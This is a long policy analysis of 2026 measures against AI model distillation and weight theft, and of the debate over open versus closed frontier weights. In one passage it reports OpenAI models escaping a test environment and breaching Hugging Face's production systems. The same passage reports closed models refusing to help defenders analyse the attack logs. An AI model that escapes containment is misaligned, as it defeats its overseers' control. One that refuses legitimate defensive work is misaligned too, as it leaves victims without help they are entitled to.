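Some details would limit the bill's effect. The Entity List vote appears to cover only extraction after the first assessment, so the 2026 campaigns would not trigger it, though the asset freeze could still apply to them. The bill covers only foreign organisations, so an American company that distilled a rival's model would not be listed. A service that only hides its users' location, to help people in China or Russia reach the open internet, would not count as a supplier of fraudulent accounts.

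The bill's reliance on terms of service remains its weakest point. 何 (2026) reports two proposed remedies in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*. Congress could require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction before anyone counts as an attacker, and it could make the government publish a summary of the evidence for each name on the list. Both are good ideas. Requiring fraud would spare foreign researchers who openly buy answers under their own names. Publishing evidence would answer the best criticism of the accusations so far, that outsiders can't check them.

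The strongest argument for the bill is its assessment, which Just Security expects to reveal how much distillation contributes to each laboratory's models. But the Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that the extra work would require only about five full-time employees and cost $35 million up to 2031. Measuring the contribution properly would require access to training records in China or expensive experiments, and five people are unlikely to manage either. The office also expects the bill's penalties to affect very few additional people and organisations.

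In April, the U.S. House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it 43–0. It had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. Its supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress with Democratic majorities. The unanimous committee vote suggests that they could find support there.

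Two other members of the House, a Republican and a Democrat, introduced a more modest bill on 22 October. The bill would have NIST, the federal standards agency, work with companies to define a distillation attack and write voluntary standards for preventing one, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. It would be more sensible to agree on a definition before deciding on penalties.

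### Sanctions as a threat

On 22 July, the day Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "open source is not open season on American IP" (Güldoğan, 2026, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*). He said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies that ran covert, industrial-scale campaigns.

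The government has since used both tools against Chinese technology companies, but on other grounds. In October it imposed sanctions over Ding's theft of Google's documents. On 23 November BIS added a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, Apex Enterprise Solutions, to the Entity List, along with the data centre company Megaspeed and five other firms. BIS said there was a significant risk that they were diverting restricted chips or would do so. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips, according to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*.

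To list a company, BIS needs only reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the company threatens American national security or foreign policy interests. A Just Security article argues that the public record on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax already meets this legal standard.

Listing these companies may not stop the copying. BIS listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. About a year and a half later, by Anthropic's account, Zhipu ran 3.4 million exchanges with Claude in 17 days. A listing restricts what American companies may send, but it does not stop anyone from opening an account under a false name. A company that has already lost its legal supply of American chips also has less to fear from further penalties. Zhipu is only one case, and listings may have deterred other companies, but it is the most relevant case available.

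Listed companies have also created new subsidiaries within weeks and continued operating through them. A BIS rule would have automatically extended restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed parties, but the US government suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

Just Security proposes penalties in three stages. The US government would first add the laboratories that copy models to the Entity List, which restricts exports to them. It would then forbid American cloud companies to sell these laboratories computing services for training AI, and impose sanctions on the individuals and account resellers involved in the copying. If the copying continued, it would freeze the laboratories' American assets. The second stage fits distillation best because resellers supply the access that copying depends on, though new resellers could replace those sanctioned.

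These penalties would also affect American companies that have built products on Chinese open models, because an asset freeze would make it unclear whether they could keep using them. China could retaliate by restricting exports of heavy rare earths, which the United States has little capacity to process.

Sanctions also have to withstand legal challenges. Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* reports that Alibaba challenged its place on the Pentagon's list of companies that allegedly support the Chinese military, and that a federal judge blocked some of the resulting restrictions in late October. That list has a different legal standard, but the ruling is a reason to build a solid record of evidence before naming anyone for distillation.

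### Rented chips abroad

The measure most likely to slow Chinese developers applies to chips rather than to models or their answers. Chinese companies that could not buy the best AI chips could still rent them in data centres outside China, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals.

Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know that the data centre will, or very probably will, give a company based in China or one of about 20 other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule can also cover chips already installed if the data centre later serves such a company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Chip suppliers must ask who a data centre's customers are and treat a refusal to answer as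 a warning sign. The licence requirement also applies when someone else rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, with an exception for companies based in the United States that meet reporting requirements.

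The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores roughly 15,800. The limit is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s, close to the figure of 750 in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

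Training time is the number of operations divided by the chips' combined speed. The table assumes 750 H100s working at 40% of their 16-bit speed, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. For the student model, it also assumes six training operations per weight for each token, a common approximation, and answers of 2,000 tokens.

| Training job | Operations | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| A student with 32 billion weights, on 4 million answers | 1.5 × 10²¹ | about an hour and a half |
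| Kimi K2.5's final run, by Epoch AI's estimate | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | about 7½ months |
| A run of 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ | nearly 11 years |

A Chinese company can therefore rent enough computing power to train on stolen answers without coming near the limit. Training a flagship-sized student model would take many times longer than the first row suggests, but still far less time than the model's initial training. The rule does limit that initial training, as well as the reinforcement learning that turns a partial copy into a competitive model.

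Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects measures against distillation to affect the smaller updates that Chinese laboratories release in the near term, and the computing rule to affect their next flagship models. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres than other developers do. BIS said on 1 December that some operators already serving such customers must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. It will judge requests case by case, so the rule's effect depends on how many it grants.

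Other American decisions work against such restrictions. By 11 May Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Alibaba's share was 75,000, about 100 times as many as the new rule lets a company rent without a licence. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chip to China. Members of both parties now want to write stricter limits into the defence bill.

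Data centres across South-East Asia will bear much of the burden, losing customers and handling more paperwork. The rule also gives Chinese developers another reason to switch to Huawei's chips. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen at first, but thinks the switch could eventually leave China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

### China's draft controls

China is now trying to stop its own AI technology from leaving the country. On 16 October its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that exporters may not send abroad or may send only with a licence. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, analysed the parts on AI. A large model would need a licence if it met any one of three tests:

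- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion weights.
- Its capability is at a "global leading" level, meaning among the top ten in the world in mainstream evaluations.

The first test matches the American threshold of January 2025 but would currently cover no models, because the largest known Chinese training runs fell below it, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The second would cover four recent models, including Kimi K3, but a developer could avoid it by building a model with slightly fewer weights. The third is extremely broad, because a model could qualify through overall performance, a specialised skill, safety, training efficiency or how often people use it, and the draft names no official ranking.

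The licence would cover weights, intermediate versions saved during training, source code, architecture designs, and methods for training and running a model efficiently. The draft deals with know-how much more directly than anything the US government has proposed. It exempts technology that is already public, which gives developers a reason to release their models before the rules become final.

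One part, which took effect at once, requires companies to register before they export any of the listed technologies. They must also register exports they have begun but not finished. The requirement covers selling the technology, licensing it abroad and transferring control of it to a foreign owner. The form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open release. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 5 November, almost three weeks after registration began, so the interim system did not prevent the release of a very large open model.

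Ten days after that proposal, the commerce ministry published draft rules to protect Chinese trade secrets. *Sanctions Update* (2026), from the law firm Steptoe, explains that the ministry could punish a foreign organisation if an investigation found that it had infringed a Chinese trade secret and so threatened national interests. The ministry could bar the organisation from investing in or trading with China and refuse entry to its staff. It could act on a real threat before any harm was done, and lift the penalties if the organisation stopped or paid compensation.

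The timing suggests a reply to the American sanctions imposed exactly a week earlier over Ding's theft, but China had been tightening its rules all year. In June it extended trade secret protection explicitly to data and algorithms. Since September it has been able to stop citizens from leaving the country if they have endangered national security by breaking technology export rules.

The public could comment on the export list until 15 November and on the trade secret rules until 24 November. If the ministries adopt the drafts as written, the trade secret penalties will matter most to foreign companies with customers or factories in China. They would hardly affect Anthropic, which doesn't sell Claude there. The rules also create uncertainty for Chinese companies that share technology with their own foreign subsidiaries.

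### Where protection is thinnest

| Measure | Status | What it can reach | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| US control on closed weights, January 2025 | Never enforced, now rescinded | Weights that a company sends abroad | Licences for honest developers |
| Commerce letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Withdrawn | Answers from two hosted models | Every customer lost access |
| NSTM-4 | In effect | Answers, through warnings and advice | Slight |
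| H.R. 8283 | Approved in committee | Answers, through public naming and penalties | May catch honest foreign researchers |
| Sanctions for distillation | Threatened | A copier's money and suppliers | Retaliation, and trouble for users of Chinese open models |
| US computing rule, November 2026 | In effect | Rented computing power | Costs for data centres, and more demand for Huawei's chips |
| China's export list, October 2026 | Proposed, with registration in effect | Weights and know-how that leave China | May discourage open releases |
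| China's trade secret rules, October 2026 | Proposed | Know-how taken by foreigners | Uncertainty for companies working in China |

None of the American measures requires developers to protect their weights better. The January 2025 rule came closest, because it set security conditions for some data centres abroad, but it is no longer in force. Since then, Washington has focused mostly on distillation, probably because companies keep catching people doing it. Stealing weights is already illegal, so new penalties would deter little further theft. RAND thought developers would probably need practical help from security agencies to defend against the most capable states. The October bill would give NIST security work to do, but that work concerns distillation, and the resulting standards would be voluntary.

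## Should frontier models be closed or open if they can be copied?

No measure governments had adopted by December 2026 can reliably stop a determined copier, so developers have to choose how to release a model knowing that rivals may copy part of it. Nearly everyone in the dispute wants some models open and others closed. They disagree about the few models at the frontier and about how long the weights should stay private.

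### Who wants what

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models private, and Anthropic has defended this most fully. In a statement of 27 July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and said the company had never advocated banning open weights. He asked for tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Interconnects reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI calls open weights "inherently decelerationist" because open models reduce what the leading companies can earn, which leaves them less money for the next model.

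Nvidia, Meta and many smaller companies want developers to be free to publish weights, and so does the Chinese leadership. At a conference in Shanghai in July, President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" and for preventing a new historical injustice in AI, according to Scientific American. Moonshot said publishing Kimi K3's weights lowers barriers, encourages innovation and gives users more privacy, Caixin Global reports. Nathan Lambert of Interconnects thinks Chinese laboratories first chose openness for practical reasons, because they needed users, attention and feedback. Alibaba, for example, historically sold its largest models only through its cloud.

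A developer can also give selected users access to a model first. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI reserves GPT-5.6's strongest defensive hacking abilities for approved users, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*.

The remaining position is to publish the weights only of models that are behind the frontier. Lambert considers it very safe for the best models to stay closed for several months before similar open ones appear. OpenAI and Google already publish open models that are weaker than their best closed ones, but on no fixed schedule. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving American laboratories the antitrust protection they want for cooperating against theft and distillation, if they release capable open models on a predictable schedule after independent risk evaluations. The think tank admits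 that few models would be both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish.

### The July letter

In July 2026 some American officials were reportedly considering banning companies from using Chinese open models. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter with 25 signatories that defended open weights. Microsoft posted the same letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on its own site.

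OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign at first, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Amazon and SpaceX, but Anthropic had not.

Closed developers gave up little by signing the letter, because it does not commit anyone to publish a model. The signatories ask the government to expand access to computing, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful extraction, which they want targeted laws and commercial rules to address. OpenAI could therefore sign without dropping its complaints about Moonshot. Its chief executive, Sam Altman,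 said he wanted the United States to win in both open and proprietary models, according to The National's *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open AI models* (2026).

Axios points out that a company's business helps predict its position. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that nobody else has. Lambert has a stake too, since Interconnects signed the letter.

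### The case for keeping weights private

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can monitor use, improve the safeguards, cut off an abuser or withdraw the model. It loses these options once the weights are public. The letter's signatories concede that a release puts weights beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

The best argument against closed models is that the developer's control can fail, and can hurt the people it is meant to protect. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, exploited an unknown software flaw and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Keeping the weights private did not prevent the attack. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, closed commercial models refused on security grounds, so its staff used open models that they could run themselves.

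That incident is good evidence that filters can block defenders during an attack, but much weaker evidence for publishing the weights of the models that broke in, because anyone could then run similar agents without supervision. A developer could instead verify security teams in advance and relax the filters for them, although a victim that had not enrolled before an attack would still have to wait for verification.

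The power to withdraw a model also makes its customers dependent on the developer and its government. Fable's customers lost access for 19 days because of an American order. AISI lists protection from such changes as a benefit of open weights.

### The case for publishing them

The signatories' comparison of open models with open-source software, which many people can inspect and repair, is only partly right. A programmer can read a faulty line of code and publish a correction, but nobody can read trillions of weights that way. An attacker also has no reason to install a safer version of a model. Outside researchers need weights for some safety work, including some of AISI's, but a developer can give selected researchers access to the weights without releasing them to everyone.

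The signatories also argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Amodei replies that broad access could just as easily help attackers more than defenders. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while making and distributing a defence takes years.

Software is easier to defend because a developer can copy a finished fix to millions of machines at almost no cost. It could therefore be reasonable to publish a model that is good at hacking but not one that is equally good at biology. Amodei wants to use safety tests to settle such questions. Tests can measure what a model can do, but not how quickly software users will install fixes or factories will make vaccines, so the decision would still rest partly on forecasts.

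Competition is a stronger argument, because good evidence shows that customers use open models heavily. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) summarises a November report by Republicans on the House homeland security committee and the House committee on China. In August, 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter, which directs requests to different models, went to open models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API. Airbnb told the investigators that closed models gave it limited flexibility. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all businesses, but its figures also omit companies that run open models on their own machines.

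Ball replies that lower margins for the leading companies slow the whole field. Lambert agrees but welcomes this, because it spreads power among more companies and gives society more time to adapt.

Open weights also free customers from depending on a few American companies, but those customers may come to depend on Chinese developers instead. The Manhattan Institute says several Chinese models write less secure code depending on who is asking. The congressional report warns of risks that ordinary security tests might miss. Uren finds this warning vague because any AI system could have such risks, and notes that the delivery company DoorDash already treats these models' outputs as untrusted. If Chinese developers stop releasing new weights, companies can keep using the ones they have but will gradually fall behind.

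### Marginal risk as a test

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to judge such claims in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They ask about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Someone who claims that an open model is dangerous should answer six questions.

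1. Who could use the model to cause what harm?
2. How much of that harm can people already do without it?
3. How well do existing defences work?
4. What evidence shows that the open model adds to the harm?
5. How hard would it be to defend against the addition?
6. Which assumptions and uncertainties does the answer depend on?

When Kapoor and colleagues applied these questions to earlier studies of misuse, including hacking and biological weapons, they found too little evidence to judge the marginal risk. Many studies showed that a model could help with something harmful but did not compare it with a search engine or an existing tool.

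How much publishing a model's weights would add to the capabilities anyone can already download depends on the model. On ExploitBench, which measures how well models build attacks on browser flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32% in July, according to UK AISI and CAISI. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports scores of 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. Publishing GPT-5.5's weights that month would have added modestly to those capabilities, and publishing Mythos Preview's would have added much more.

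Experts disagree about how much more harm a higher-scoring model would cause. Lambert wrote in July that the consequences of releasing Mythos openly would be "relatively minor", while acknowledging that there were few public evaluations. Anthropic said that misuse of such a model could cause severe harm. Neither has published an estimate of how many additional attacks would succeed.

Assessing only the marginal risk of each release can miss harm that builds up over many releases. If each new open model adds 5% to the expected harm, every release looks minor, but ten of them add 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Each developer can point out that the previous one had already published something nearly as dangerous. A regulator can avoid this problem by also measuring the total increase in expected harm since a fixed date.

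### American policy since 2024

The Biden administration adopted much of this reasoning. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published a report on models with widely available weights. The agency found too little evidence to justify restricting them but did not rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs, and act if the risks grew.

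The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more enthusiastic about open models than the NTIA, which had mainly considered whether they were too risky to allow. The plan sought ways for the United States to lead in open models, and described them as valuable to American influence because businesses and researchers around the world might adopt them as standards. It said that developers should decide whether to release their models, and proposed better access to computing for start-ups and academics.

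Chinese successes made that policy harder to maintain. Officials wanted American open models to spread but also considered restricting the Chinese ones that dominated the field. Lambert cites an Axios report that the White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach.

The White House has been consistently lenient towards American open models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that in August 2026 it gave companies a plan for testing frontier models before release, with open models exempted. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, citing American media, reported that the White House is asking companies to voluntarily submit closed American models with the most advanced hacking skills, and that open models might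 face review later if they make a breakthrough.

The exemption made sense in August 2026, when no American open model was close to the frontier. But it is a poor permanent rule, because testing before release matters most for open models, which developers can't correct after release as they can closed ones.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that six companies signed an accord in September promising internal controls and outside audits, which President Trump described as "self-policing". On 24 November a White House official told Reuters that the administration's long-standing policy was to strongly support open weights, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. The congressional report published that month recommends building up American open models as well as cracking down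 on distillation.

### Does copying make closure pointless?

If rivals can copy a closed model anyway, keeping it closed may seem to deprive honest users of its weights while protecting nobody. But AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders, and copying may only shorten it. A simple model of the benefit is

B = (L − c) × r

where L is the number of months before open models would match the closed one without copying, c is the number of months that copying removes, and r is what defenders achieve in each month of lead.

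Suppose L is eight months, and r is the share of dangerous flaws in widely used software that defenders fix each month. The last column assumes that fast defenders also need two months to get organised.

| Months lost to copying | Lead left | Slow defenders (1% a month) | Fast defenders (5% a month) | Fast defenders who start two months late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 months | 8% | 40% | 30% |
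| 2 | 6 months | 6% | 30% | 20% |
| 4 | 4 months | 4% | 20% | 10% |
| 8 | none | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Copying makes it pointless to keep a model closed only if it removes the defenders' entire lead. Fast defenders with half the lead still fix two and a half times as much as slow defenders with all of it. Copying does more damage if defenders start late. Losing four months of an eight-month lead then removes two thirds of the benefit instead of half.

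The evidence on distillation suggests that copying removes part of the benefit of keeping models closed. By the earlier estimates, the lag is six to eight months and would be nine without distillation. Copying therefore shortens the lag by one to three months, and closure keeps between two thirds and nearly nine tenths of its benefit. These estimates concern general ability, so the loss for hacking could be larger or smaller.

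#### When the copy stays secret

Closure also has a cost, because people without access could have used the model for defence, research or business. Let u be the value they lose each month, measured in the same units as r. If a copier publishes an equally good open model, the excluded users get it at the same time as the attackers, and the net benefit is

(L − c) × (r − u)

If r is larger than u, closure is worth having for as long as the lead lasts, and copying reduces the benefit without making it negative. A stolen copy that stays secret is worse. The thief gets the model early, but the excluded users still wait the full L months, so the net benefit becomes

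(L − c) × r − L × u

With r at 5 points a month and u at 2, closure with an eight-month lead is worth 24 points if nobody copies the model. That falls to 9 points if an equally good open copy appears after three months, and to −1 if a thief gets a secret copy at that point instead. The last figure exaggerates the damage when the thief is a single state, because the developer keeps its lead over everyone else. Still, it shows why a developer that withholds a model from honest users needs to guard the weights well.

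#### Do large copying campaigns show that closure works?

Supporters of closed models can also cite the alleged campaigns as evidence that these models have something open ones lack. Otherwise, Chinese companies would hardly have made the effort to collect nearly 200 million exchanges, if Anthropic's counts are right.

The campaigns suggest that the closed models' answers were valuable. Copiers also came back for each new model, which suggests earlier copies were incomplete or soon out of date. But the answers in a large campaign cost only a few million dollars at list prices, so a company might collect them even if they helped only a little. Nobody can tell from a campaign's size whether defenders used the lead well.

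When Anthropic's models became harder to access, Moonshot and DeepSeek reportedly switched to copying OpenAI's. Anthropic saw no attempts to copy its restricted Mythos models. Limiting who can use a model therefore seems to protect it better than only keeping its weights private.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos Preview is the best real example of how defenders use a lead. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave the model to about 50 organisations for defensive work on their own and open-source software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. In June it invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

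Anthropic said it withheld the model from the public because no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse, and because it expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. A week after repeating these reasons in June, it released Fable 5 to the public with filters on hacking requests. Public access to its strongest hacking skills then depended on how well those filters worked.

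#### How large was the lead?

Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks and put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. The benchmarks mostly measure how well a model builds working attacks. According to R&D World, security expert Bruce Schneier called the project a public relations play and noted that the security company Aisle had found the same flaws with older, cheaper public models.

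These claims are compatible because finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. Drew Dennison, a co-founder of the security company Semgrep, told SC Media that the open Chinese model GLM-5.2 beat Claude Code at detecting one common kind of flaw, but that no open model was close to Mythos at producing working attacks. If he is right, withholding Mythos hindered attackers more than defenders, who could do much of their search for flaws with public models.

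The lead over other closed developers was much shorter. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 passed Mythos Preview on ExploitBench about three months after Glasswing began. The preparation time continued partly because OpenAI also restricted its model. If either company had published its weights, the other's restrictions would have achieved little.

#### What defenders did with it

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (May 2026) reports that the project's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

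The best independent evidence about large companies comes from Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, who compared 13 companies that had access with Chinese and Russian companies that did not. The companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, adding about 36 per company each month, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. If that average holds for all 13, the total increase was nearly 470 flaws a month.

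Mosk also found that the share of these companies' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. The share fell because the companies disclosed many more flaws while the number exploited stayed the same. It is reassuring that publishing so many more flaws does not seem to have given attackers more to exploit. The benefit of removing the flaws may also come later, when attackers have models that could have found them.

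Mosk acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Anthropic chose the companies, China has different disclosure rules, and a fix protects users only once they install it. Companies outside the programme also benefited unexpectedly. Independent researchers who had worked only on the participants' software reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software.

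The results for open-source software look much worse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 flaws that Anthropic said it had found by 2 November and only 217 (about 0.6%) that its public ledger marked as fixed. But most of the findings had not reached the software's maintainers. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Anthropic had reported about 5,100 distinct flaws to maintainers, including the 217, so maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. The ledger probably misses some fixes, and some of the reports were wrong. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 reports and rejected 19.

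The two results differ mainly because of who does the repairs. A large company can assign paid engineers to its own code, while open-source projects often depend on volunteers, some of whom asked Anthropic to slow down. In the lead-time model, r is high for the companies and very low for open-source software. The ledger recorded only 15 new fixes between 8 September and 2 November, or about eight a month. At that rate, two more months of lead would add about 16 recorded fixes. Paying people to check and repair open-source code would probably achieve more than keeping the model private longer.

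Staged access also leaves one company deciding who gets protection first. Anthropic excludes companies controlled from China and Russia, even though people in other countries use those companies' software. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors. A public list of criteria and a right of appeal would partly address the objection that one company decides who gets access.

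### Who would gain if Chinese developers stopped publishing weights?

China's draft export controls could make large open releases harder, and Chinese developers might also keep their best models private to earn more from them. Moonshot, which is reportedly considering a stock market listing, had annual recurring revenue of only about $300 million in June.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would benefit most clearly, because their customers would have fewer cheap alternatives. Western developers of open models, such as Mistral and Amazon, would also face less competition. American companies that build on Chinese models would pay more or accept weaker models. Anysphere, for example, built a coding model on Kimi K2.5.

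Chinese developers would gain some secrecy by closing their models but could lose customers abroad. When Kimi K3 came out, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it ran short of computing power. Publishing the weights let other companies serve the model on their own hardware. If Kimi were closed, Moonshot would need many more of the chips that the United States is trying to withhold. ChinaTalk credits openness with winning Chinese companies trust and users around the world, at the cost of revenue.

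If Chinese companies kept their weights private, criminals could no longer download each new model and remove its refusals. Defenders would have more time to prepare, although older weights would remain in circulation. The Chinese army could still get models directly from the companies, and Amodei argues that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the army and security services. Foreign governments would also find it harder to learn what new Chinese models could do, because CAISI and AISI could no longer test them without asking the developers.

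### Which disagreements are about facts?

Evidence could settle much of the dispute. Researchers can measure how far open models trail closed ones at building attacks, how quickly defenders fix flaws, and how much distillation shortens the closed models' lead. They can also test whether safeguards still work after users modify a model. Amodei and the letter's signatories disagree about whether wide access to models helps defenders more than attackers, and the answer may differ between hacking and biology.

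Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same measurements. Ball and Lambert agree that open models reduce the leading companies' profits and slow their investment, but Ball regrets this and Lambert welcomes it. People can also agree that an open release has a 1% chance of helping someone cause a disaster and still disagree about whether cheaper AI for millions of people justifies that risk.

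The deepest disagreement is over whether a company, a government or each user should decide what a powerful model may do, which is a political choice. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "Dario believes frontier AI is too powerful to distribute" and warned that compulsory tests would leave new models waiting in a queue. Sacks also predicted that China would not accept the same constraints. Talks with Beijing could test that prediction, and Amodei thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible. Xi's complaint about injustice also concerns who decides, because a closed American model leaves people in other countries dependent on decisions made in San Francisco and Washington.
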